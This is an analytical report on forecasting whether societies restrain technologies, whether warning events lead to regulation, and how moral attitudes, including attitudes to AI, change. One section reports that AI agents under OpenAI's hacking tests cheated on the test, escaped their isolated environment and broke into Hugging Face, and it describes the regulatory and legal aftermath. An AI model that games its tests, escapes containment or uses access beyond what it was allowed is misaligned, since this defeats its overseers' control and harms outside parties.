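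Scientists restrained their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments because they feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California, researchers replaced this pause with voluntary guidelines. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the guidelines still prohibited especially dangerous work, such as experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

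The pause lasted about seven months. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded. The strictest rules lasted less than three years, and the agency substantially relaxed them from 1979 as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

Human reproductive cloning became a practical question in February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many people thought copying a person was wrong in itself. Others worried about the child's health, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Few companies stood to profit. The UK banned reproductive cloning in 2001 and many other countries have similar laws, though the US has no federal ban. In almost 30 years, nobody has credibly reported cloning a person,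 even though the magazine WIRED routinely presented human cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002, as Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability*.

Europe and the United States responded differently to genetically modified crops. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and they now make up more than 90% of US maize, soybeans and cotton. In Europe, the mad cow disease crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. Many Europeans also thought it wrong to tamper with nature, or didn't want a few American seed companies to control farming. The EU approved no new modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize. Yet the EU imports millions of tonnes of modified soybeans a year, mostly for animal feed. Forecasters who use this case have to decide what counts as restraint, because the halt in approvals lasted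 less than six years but European farmers have grown few modified crops for 28 years.

### Do societies turn down valuable technologies?

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that they often do. She listed technologies that safety or ethical concerns seemed to have slowed drastically, including all four above and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concluded that economic pressure to pursue a technology is weaker than people commonly think.

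AI Impacts then studied three cases in more detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines after conventional trials. AI Impacts attributes part of this caution to incentives, since officials get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. If governments create an agency to approve AI models, a forecaster should expect it to share this bias towards refusal.

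Restraint may also be more common than it looks. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas points out that people forget the weapons that states abandoned. By his count, states considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. He has also collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though many still need investigation.

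The main opposing argument is that AI is too valuable to give up. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that societies can delay a technology, but argue that they can't forgo one that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They dismiss nuclear power as a precedent because coal, gas and other sources can largely replace it. They think nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute, are a better comparison, and many countries built those. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but think it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage.

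They also list controls that failed, such as US restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. An earlier review by Erdil and Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), describes how Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s until Britain repealed the bans in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that regulation might delay AI's economic impact but was unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

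Competition between countries adds to the pressure against restraint. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in September that China would not pause if the US did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

### Testing both arguments on the four cases

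Grace's argument holds only if the restrained technologies were valuable and concern about safety or ethics held them back. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe fit best, though cheap gas and high building costs also hurt nuclear power. Human cloning is a weaker example because people gave up little economic value by not pursuing it. Recombinant DNA was extremely valuable, but scientists restrained it only briefly, so it is better evidence for temporary pauses than for lasting restraint.

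AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases concerns who would have gained from the restrained technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, so no company can collect most of that value and use it to fight for more plants. AI developers sell their product directly, so they can collect more of its value. Lasting restraint of AI is therefore less likely than the nuclear case alone would suggest.

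Barnett and colleagues' argument fits all four cases. Italy could burn gas or import electricity, European farmers could plant ordinary seed, and most infertile couples had other ways to have children. Recombinant DNA had no good substitute for many purposes, and the restrictions on it soon loosened.

But it's easy to decide afterwards that a technology people gave up had no decisive advantage. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that this makes the argument impossible to disprove. A fairer test would use what people thought before they knew the outcome, and by that test nuclear power looks more like a counterexample. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, and the country ended up with about 100.

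Two of the military and industrial examples are also weaker than they seem. Britain's export bans were meant to preserve its lead, and it never stopped its own factories from using the machines. The bans are evidence that a technology is hard to contain, but not that a society can't give one up. Most states that considered nuclear weapons decided against them, but nine have them today. That record gives some reason to expect a particular country to hold back, but not to expect every country to do so.

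Part of the disagreement is over how to treat a delay, which Grace counts as slowing AI down and Barnett and colleagues regard as postponing the inevitable. A ten-year delay would greatly affect a forecast of whether AGI arrives by 2035 but hardly affect a forecast of whether it ever arrives.

### How the choice of class changes the base rate

In the table, a technology counts as restrained if laws, regulations or strong norms kept its use far below what was possible for at least ten years. A technology is general-purpose if it has uses across much of the economy. Only one of the four main cases, recombinant DNA, is general-purpose, so the general-purpose row also includes electricity, computers and industrial machinery.

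| Reference class | Technologies counted | Restrained in at least one major economy | Restrained in all major economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cases | Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, human cloning, modified crops | 3 of 4 (67%) | 1 of 4 (33%) |
| Dangerous technologies | Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, modified crops | 2 of 3 (60%) | 0 of 3 (20%) |
| General-purpose technologies | Recombinant DNA, industrial machinery, electricity, computers | 0 of 4 (17%) | 0 of 4 (17%) |
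| Technologies with strong moral objections | Human cloning, modified crops | 2 of 2 (75%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

The percentages come from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples. If k of n past cases had the outcome, the rule estimates the chance for the next case as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This stops a forecaster from concluding that something is impossible because it didn't happen in four cases, or certain because it happened in two.

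The estimated chance that at least one major economy will restrain AI ranges from 17% to 75%, depending on the reference class, and AI arguably belongs in every class. As *Multitudinous outside views* points out, a forecaster needs some idea of similarity before choosing a class, so the base rate is less objective than it looks. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), suggested using several classes and thinking further if they disagree, as they do here.

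AI Impacts looked for technologies that people resisted, and Barnett and colleagues listed controls that failed, so neither collection can supply a base rate of restraint. The four main cases are also a biased sample because people fought hard over all of them, so their base rate is at best the chance of restraint once a technology has met serious opposition. To estimate the chance for any new technology, someone would have to list cases without knowing how each turned out.

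### Adjusting for differences

After choosing a base rate, the forecaster asks how AI differs from the past cases. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI. But AI Impacts thinks the nuclear precedent will be more relevant if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can track. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a plan for governments to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This plan would be much harder to enforce if developers could train dangerous models on a few chips.

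A forecaster can make the adjustment using odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster starts with a 50% chance of restraint, or odds of 1 to 1, and judges that early profits are three times as common among technologies that escaped restraint as among those that didn't. AI has early profits, so the odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25%. AI also depends on large facilities. If that feature is twice as common among restrained technologies as among unrestrained ones, the odds rise to 2 to 3, or 40%. Multiplying the odds by both ratios assumes that the two features are independent of each other within each group.

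Four cases are too few to estimate those factors of three and two reliably. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjustments can bring back the bias the method is meant to remove, and recommends making them only on strong evidence. The method may also be unsuitable for AGI. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) advises against using it when a new project is radically different from earlier ones, and many people expect AGI to be radically different.

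Even long-standing restraint can end quickly when it depends on a norm within a small community and one respected member rejects that norm. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo for decades. According to AI Impacts, after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than 20-fold in two years.

### Do warning events produce regulation?

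Many forecasts of AI regulation depend on a warning event, a harmful or alarming incident that could prompt a stronger response. Political scientists call these focusing events. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or could be, and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. Birkland found that they can push an issue up the political agenda, but that change also depends on organised groups that can use them. John Kingdon had argued in 1984 that opportunities for new policy are brief, and that advocates need a proposal ready when one comes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the early nuclear era, when ambitious plans briefly became politically viable but mostly failed.

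Congress had debated oil-spill liability for more than a decade without agreeing on a comprehensive law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled oil. Seventeen months later, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls and made companies pay more for spills.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez had spilled in 1989. The House passed a bill on offshore drilling that July, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress left in place the $75 million limit on damages that the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 had set for offshore rigs. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for several months and tightened its safety rules, so a forecast of stricter rules would have been right only if it expected them to come from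 regulators rather than from a new law. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the spill would have expected Congress to do more in 2010 than in 1990.

Forecasters can easily overestimate the effect of disasters if they study only the laws that passed. Suppose that eight of ten safety laws followed a disaster, each a different one, but that there were 100 disasters in the same period. Although most of the laws followed a disaster, only 8% of the disasters led to a law. The 8% is the relevant rate for a forecaster estimating whether a new disaster will lead to a law.

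Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists some AI incidents that changed little. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code software to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful attacks. This led to little more than a congressional hearing that also covered other technologies. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT in attacks on nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, which received little attention. Digital Spirits suspects that later incidents got a stronger response partly because the AI companies themselves stressed their importance. If that's right, a forecaster should consider who will announce an incident as well as how much harm it will do.

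A warning event can also produce a response that doesn't match what went wrong. As AI Impacts observes, Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactor designs, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been trying to cheat on the test. Liu reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 took part in the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21.

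Some of what governments did after the break-in was already under way before it. The order creating voluntary testing, the directive against Anthropic's models and the request to limit GPT-5.6 all came in June. The testing order led to the framework that officials finished in August. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) traces the administration's change of approach to the debut of Mythos in April, and notes that the White House was already considering an industry-run standards body the week before OpenAI's disclosure.

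Other responses clearly resulted from the break-in because they concern what OpenAI did. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Hugging Face tightened their security. Anthropic searched its records and found three similar incidents. On August 3, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on September 9 and chaired a hearing on September 30. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law.

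The most serious government response so far came from California. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack. The state sued on November 16, about four months after the break-in. Its demands include orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and penalties of $2,500 for each violation (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

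California sued OpenAI even though AI was a major source of the state's income. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is some evidence against the view that economic value prevents governments from acting, but it is much milder than a ban.

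Several responses had more than one cause. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build "kill switches" for their models. Its sponsors cited the break-in, but one also cited the June action against Anthropic. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI urged Congress in September to adopt mandatory national safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that by then Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches by their own agents, and two researchers' warnings about human extinction had gone viral.

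By early December Congress had passed no AI law in response to the break-in, but it is too early to class the case with Deepwater Horizon. The law that followed the Exxon Valdez spill took 17 months, and the same interval here would end in December 2027. A forecast made in July that a state would sue OpenAI within six months has already proved correct, while a forecast of a federal law by the end of 2027 is still open.

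## Forecasting changes in moral attitudes

Human cloning and genetically modified crops met strong moral objections, and both remain heavily restricted in at least some major economies. Forecasters therefore have reason to ask whether moral objections to AI will grow. They can extend the past trend in an opinion, work out which side has the more widely persuasive arguments, or write a scenario in which a technology changes what people think is right. Extending a trend requires years of survey results. Comparing arguments works even for an issue with no history, but it relies on a theory of how people change their minds. Writing a scenario requires no survey data, but it doesn't produce a probability.

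### Extending a trend

A straight line is the simplest way to extend a trend, but a line that keeps rising will eventually pass 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by converting y, the share of people who hold an opinion, into log odds:

logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y))

Forecasters can project a trend in public support by converting the percentages to log odds, extending the line on that scale, and converting the result back to a percentage. If support rose from 20% to 30% over the past decade, the log odds rose by 0.54. Adding another 0.54 gives a forecast of 42% for the end of the next decade. A steady trend in log odds changes the percentage fastest when people are evenly divided and more slowly as support approaches 100%.

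Moral opinions often follow long trends. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) notes that Americans have moved in a liberal direction on a wide range of issues over 40 to 50 years. But a trend doesn't explain why opinion is moving, and a few surveys are too noisy to show a trend reliably. For example, by 2024 the Sentience Institute had only three survey results on banning sentient AI.

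### Why some arguments persuade more people

Moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015, tries to explain these trends. It makes four assumptions:

1. People hear arguments for different moral opinions from one another and from the media.
2. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to almost everyone. Arguments about authority, loyalty and purity matter to conservatives but much less to liberals.
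3. People broadly agree on which arguments can justify which opinion, whatever their own view.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind that matters to them.

An opinion has an argument advantage if harm, fairness and liberty justify it better than they justify the opposite opinion. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gay marriage. Supporters usually appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents usually appeal to purity and authority, so acceptance has the advantage.

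A simple model with invented numbers shows how this changes opinion across a whole population. Suppose half the population is liberal and half conservative, and 40% of each group holds the opinion with the advantage. In each period, one person in ten hears an argument for the view of a randomly chosen person. Conservatives who hear an argument for the opinion they don't hold always switch. Liberals who hear one always switch if it favours the opinion with the advantage, but only 70% of the time if it favours the other opinion.

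Among conservatives, 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4% adopt the opinion and 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4% abandon it, so their support stays at 40%. Among liberals, 2.4% adopt it but only 1.7% abandon it, so their support rises to 40.7%. In the next period, conservatives hear the opinion defended slightly more often because more liberals now hold it, and their support starts to rise too, although nobody in either group has thought of a new argument.

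Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested whether the two groups respond differently to moral arguments. Americans rated nine positions, such as support for universal healthcare, from −100 to 100, and again a week later. Before the second rating, some read a short argument for each position based on harm and fairness, others read one based on authority, loyalty or purity, and a control group read nothing. The table shows the average change in agreement in the final sample of 375, leaving out moderates.

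| Arguments read | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Authority, loyalty or purity | −5.5 | +4.5 |
| Harm and fairness | +5.6 | +5.7 |

The results match the theory, but participants gave their second rating immediately after reading the arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Weak effects are compatible with the theory, which requires only that arguments sometimes change people's minds and that nothing else pushes opinion in the other direction for long.

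### Turning arguments into a forecast

To measure argument advantage, researchers ask a yes-or-no moral question and show respondents a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Respondents tick the arguments that justify their own answer, then those they expect the other side to use. For each harm, fairness or liberty argument, the researchers subtract the share who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes". It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when "no" has the advantage.

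Suppose the question is whether the law should forbid employers from rejecting job applicants by AI alone. With invented numbers, and only one argument of each kind, the calculation might look like this:

| Argument | Ticked for "yes" | Ticked for "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 40% | 15% | 0.25 |
| Fairness | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Liberty | 45% | 20% | 0.25 |

The argument advantage of "yes" is the average difference, 0.30.

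The researchers then need to know how fast an advantage of a given size moves opinion. For this they use many issues with long survey records. They estimate the past trend in each opinion, and fit a straight line relating the trends to the argument advantages. The line has an intercept α and a slope β. Any single trend is noisy, but the errors partly cancel out across dozens of issues. If AA is an opinion's argument advantage, y its popularity, T the starting date and τ the length of the forecast, then

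logit(y at T+τ) = logit(y at T) + (α + β·AA)·τ

Strimling and colleagues estimated α as 0.00 and β as 0.24 for forecasts starting in 2018. If 40% of people support the law on job applicants, the log odds are −0.41 and rise by 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 per unit of time.

The paper doesn't specify whether that unit is one year or the two years between surveys. If it is one year, the log odds rise by 0.72 in ten years and support reaches 58%. If it is two years, they rise by 0.36 and support reaches 49%. The 2025 study allows a rough check because it reports changes per decade. Three opinions in that study, all about sex, had advantages of 0.33 to 0.35 and gained 0.22 to 0.25 in log odds per decade, which would raise support from 40% to about 46% in ten years. This fits the two-year unit better, although the study used a different rating scale and averaged over many countries. The code for the 2022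 paper is public, so a forecaster can check the unit before using β.

### Tests on American opinion

The researchers first tested the method on past data. They forecast the 2018 results for 63 opinions from the General Social Survey, which usually questions US adults every two years, using opinion data up to 2010, 2012, 2014 or 2016. The table compares the method's mean squared error with the errors from extending each opinion's own trend and from assuming no change. Mean squared error is the average of the squared misses in percentage points, so lower is better.

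| Forecast made from | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

The typical error over eight years, after taking square roots, was about 4.5 points for forecasts based on arguments, 5.3 for those based on trends and 6.7 for those that assumed no change. Over two years, forecasts based on arguments did no better than those based on trends. Opinions change little in so short a time, and sampling error hides most of the change.

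This was easier than real forecasting because the researchers measured the argument advantages years after 2010. If changing opinions had also changed which arguments people associated with each side, the measurements would have contained some information about the outcome. So the researchers also registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the 2020 survey results came out. They would count the method as a success if its forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change.

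The pandemic delayed the survey and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the internet. It ran from December 2020 to May 2021, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The researchers extended their forecasts to the new date and scored them on the 60 opinions that the survey included. The mean squared error was 29.7 using arguments, 29.7 using trends and 32.7 assuming no change. The argument-based method succeeded by the registered standard, but its typical error was only about 0.3 points smaller than that of assuming no change. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of opinions, against 60% for trends, and explained 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed.

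The largest errors were on subjects in the news. Between the two surveys, the police murder of George Floyd led to nationwide protests, and supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. On free speech for people who advocate military rule, the argument method did worse than assuming no change. When the researchers removed 14 opinions related to these events, the error fell to 15.7 using arguments, 18.3 using trends and 21.3 assuming no change, and the argument method predicted the direction of change correctly 76% of the time.

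They hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and forecasters don't know which opinions a future shock will affect. A warning event involving AI could change attitudes as abruptly as the events of 2020 and 2021 did. Strimling and colleagues expect such shocks to matter less over long periods, as the steady effect of arguments accumulates. The eight-year results support this, but they cover only a period that had already ended.

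### A test in 94 societies

The 2025 study tested whether the theory also holds outside the US. It used two large international survey programmes to estimate how opinion had changed on 33 moral issues in 94 societies, mostly since the 1980s. The researchers measured argument advantages by questioning 965 people in the US and Greece, whose answers agreed almost perfectly.

Across the 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and global change was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation. In the preregistered analyses, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues from one programme and 0.54 for 15 issues from the other. Opinion also moved faster towards the side with the advantage in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity.

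The table gives some of the results using all available data. The last column shows what 50% support would become after ten years, to make the rates easier to read.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in log odds per decade | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 | 65% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 | 44% |
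| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 | 59% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 | 63% |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 | 53% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 | 41% |

The theory fails most clearly on immigrants' rights. Arguments based on harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour equal rights for immigrants, yet support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the theory leaves out changes in the world, in this case a rising number of migrants and growing concern about the economic and social consequences. Forecasts of attitudes to AI may have a similar problem, since the number of AI systems and their effect on jobs could both change quickly while the moral arguments stay the same.

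The study also can't establish that harm, fairness and liberty cause opinion to change. Opinions better supported by authority, loyalty and purity tended to lose ground, with a correlation of −0.65, about as strong as the positive correlation for harm, fairness and liberty. The same pattern could arise if growing prosperity made people care less about tradition, as the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory of modernisation implies. A forecaster can use the correlation without knowing its cause, but only while that cause keeps operating. If growing prosperity is the cause, a long economic decline could stop or reverse the trends.

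### How well social scientists forecast in general

Most tests of moral argument theory come from the people who developed it. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments, held during the COVID-19 pandemic, that involved a much larger group. In the first, 86 teams forecast monthly figures for the 12 months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams, some of them returning, forecast the last six of those months.

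Teams could choose from 12 US measures:

- life satisfaction, and positive and negative emotion on social media
- support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation
- bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and stereotypes about women and careers, each measured both by direct questions and by a test of automatic associations.

The organisers gave every team more than three years of past data. They compared the forecasts with three simple statistical rules: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. For the first tournament they also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public.

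On average, the social scientists did no better than the simple rules or the public. In the first tournament, they beat all three rules on only one measure, openly stated stereotypes about women and careers. In the second, they did so on five, all concerning racial or gender bias. These measures are the closest to moral attitudes, so the result is a little more encouraging for forecasting moral attitudes than the overall average. The scientists were more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

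The more accurate teams based their forecasts on past data instead of theory or intuition alone, and they used simpler statistical models. They were also more likely to include someone who had published research on the subject or had competed in a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence did not predict its accuracy. But together, the teams' characteristics and strategies explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the measure being forecast did.

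The pandemic makes it hard to know how far these results apply to ordinary years. Several measures shifted sharply in its first months and then began to return to normal. Many forecasters had started from the last figures before the shift, so their errors were larger for the first six months than for the next six. More recent data helped teams that entered both tournaments, whose autumn forecasts were more accurate than their spring forecasts for the same six months.

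Although the results come from an unusual year, they are relevant to anyone who expects AI to disrupt society. Social scientists might do better in calmer times, but forecasts about AI may have to work in unusual years too. The tournaments provide less evidence about slow moral change because they covered at most 12 months. Even the argument method did no better than trends at two years.

### Technomoral scenarios

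Survey methods can only forecast answers to questions that someone has thought to ask. *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, 2011) proposes using technomoral scenarios to explore moral questions that do not exist yet. These scenarios are stories in which a technology and people's moral beliefs change each other. The paper argues that other methods of assessing technology leave out how morality itself changes.

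Their example concerns medical nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at close to the scale of molecules, and the moral rules for experimenting on people. An assessment that took morality as fixed would cover only whether future nanomedicine will comply with today's rules, while a technomoral scenario also covers whether nanomedicine will change them.

*Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) describes a sequence that such a story can follow. People begin with moral routines they rarely think about. A technology disturbs a routine, people argue over what to do, and they may eventually settle into a new routine.

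An invented story on the same subject as Boenink's shows how this could work. Doctors need a patient's consent to include them in a study, but not to use a test result to treat them. Then patients start to carry tiny sensors in their blood, whose readings are used for both treatment and research. Some patients complain that they have become permanent test subjects. Hospitals reply that withholding the readings would harm future patients. In one ending, society accepts a general duty to share medical data. In another, it bans research on the readings, which makes the sensors much less useful.

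Swierstra also describes how past technologies changed morality:

- **They can remove a penalty.** The risk of pregnancy had helped to enforce rules against sex before marriage. The contraceptive pill greatly reduced that risk, and within decades Dutch sexual morality had changed radically.
- **They can turn fate into choice.** Once doctors could test a fetus for severe disabilities, people began to hold parents and doctors responsible for the result. In a Dutch case in 1996, parents sued a hospital because a doctor had thought a test unnecessary despite the family's history of hereditary disease.
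- **They can make someone's interests visible.** Images of embryos helped people to see them as having moral claims. Swierstra expected the moral status of many animals to change if brain scans showed that they react to fear, pain and boredom as humans do.

These mechanisms are plausible, but it is easy to find a mechanism after a change has happened. The same mechanism can also lead to different results. As Swierstra points out, the pill could weaken a woman's position in a marriage where the risk of pregnancy had been her best reason for refusing sex. The expectation about animals can't be scored because it has no date or probability. To test it, a forecaster would have to restate it as, for example, the probability that a named survey will show majority support for a particular animal right by 2035.

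Some people who write techno-moral scenarios do not intend them as forecasts. In *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, Arnaldi describes them as a way to inform public discussion of which technological paths are desirable. Brey (2012), by contrast, argues that the ethics of emerging technology can overcome uncertainty only through methodologically sound forecasting.

### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks much of this work misleads people. His paper *If and Then* (2007) criticises arguments that start with a remote possibility and end by treating it as certain. For example, if medicine could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions immortality research today is complicit in murder. That claim drops the condition, although nobody has shown that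 the research will succeed.

In forecasting terms, these advocates have confused a conditional forecast with an unconditional one. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 60% chance of changing a moral norm. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%, but a reader absorbed in a vivid story may remember only the 60%. Nordmann adds that ethical concern is scarce, and that time spent on incredible futures leaves less for technologies already in use.

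One reply is that waiting for certainty would leave scientists without moral guidance while they can still change course. An unlikely scenario can also deserve attention if its outcome would be bad enough. This answers the complaint about wasted attention, as long as the stakes are high. It doesn't excuse forgetting that the scenario is hypothetical, but a writer can prevent that by stating how likely the scenario is.

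Nordmann criticises technomoral scenarios in a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He argues that people who have lived with a new technology will judge it by values that we can't imagine having. He recommends treating scenarios as proposals for other ways of living, to be judged by our own values, rather than as descriptions of the future.

Swierstra's account of the contraceptive pill suggests that people can predict a change in values without sharing, or perhaps even understanding, the new ones. When the pill arrived in the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would undermine established sexual morals. They were right about the direction of change, though they regarded it as corruption and many later Dutch people regarded it as liberation. But warnings that came true are easier to remember than those that didn't, so this case doesn't show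 how often such predictions succeed.

### Applying moral argument theory to AI

None of the 60 US opinions scored in 2021 or the 33 issues in the global study concerns AI, so these tests provide no direct evidence of how well the theory would predict attitudes towards AI. Applying the theory would take fairly little data, since the researchers needed only about 100 people to rate each new US opinion and the method doesn't require a past trend. The method might work reasonably well for questions about how employers may use AI, which resemble existing questions about fairness at work, but it is much less likely to work for questions about what people owe to AI systems.

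The main difficulty is that the model treats arguments as fixed. People who disagree about gay marriage still largely agree on which arguments each side can use. But people may disagree about whether deleting an AI system could harm it, because that depends on whether the system can experience anything. Scientific evidence, or just a more humanlike product, could persuade many people that arguments about harm apply, which would change the argument advantage.

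If the advantage changes over time, the forecaster has to add up the drift for each period:

logit(y at T+τ) = logit(y at T) + α·τ + β·(AA₁ + AA₂ + … + AA_τ)

Suppose 40% of people think companies should need permission to delete certain AI systems, with α = 0 and β = 0.24 as before. The opinion has an advantage of −0.1 for five periods, then a discovery raises the advantage to 0.3 for the next five. Support ends at 46%. A forecaster who measured the advantage only at the start would have predicted a fall to 34%. The formula is easy to adjust for a changing advantage, but forecasters still have to predict the discovery and how the public will interpret it.

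Undecided people cause another problem. Strimling and colleagues left out neutral answers when they calculated how popular each opinion was. Most people have already thought about capital punishment, but many have never considered whether an AI system could have rights. If 20% of the public supports an idea, 30% opposes it and 50% has no view, the method starts from 40% support. If most of the undecided later choose the same side, measured support could change substantially even if nobody who already had an opinion changes their mind.

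In the model, people hear each opinion defended about as often as others hold it. This may not be true of opinions about AI, because AI systems can take part in discussions of how people should treat them, and their developers influence what they say. A company could change which arguments its users hear by retraining a popular chatbot, even if public opinion stayed the same.

A forecaster can check the assumption about fixed arguments. On earlier issues, researchers got nearly the same argument advantage whether they asked people who held an opinion or people who rejected it. For AI, they could compare people who believe AI systems can have experiences with people who don't. If the two groups gave similar answers, the drift formula would be a reasonable starting point. If their answers differed greatly, the forecaster would first have to predict how many people will come to believe AI systems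 can have experiences.

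## Forecasting the moral standing and design of AI systems

The number of people who believe that AI systems can have experiences will depend partly on how companies design those systems. A developer can train a chatbot to describe its feelings or to deny having any, and most users have little other evidence. Customers and the law influence that choice in turn, so attitudes, laws and designs all affect one another. Forecasting whether the public will grant AI systems moral standing, meaning moral consideration for their own sake, therefore also requires predicting how companies will design them.

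Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes pressures for and against building AI systems that seem sentient. Many people may want AI companions (chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners) that seem to have emotions and desires. But worries about dependence and manipulation could deter companies from building them, and laws could require AI systems to disclose that they aren't human or forbid them from expressing sentience.

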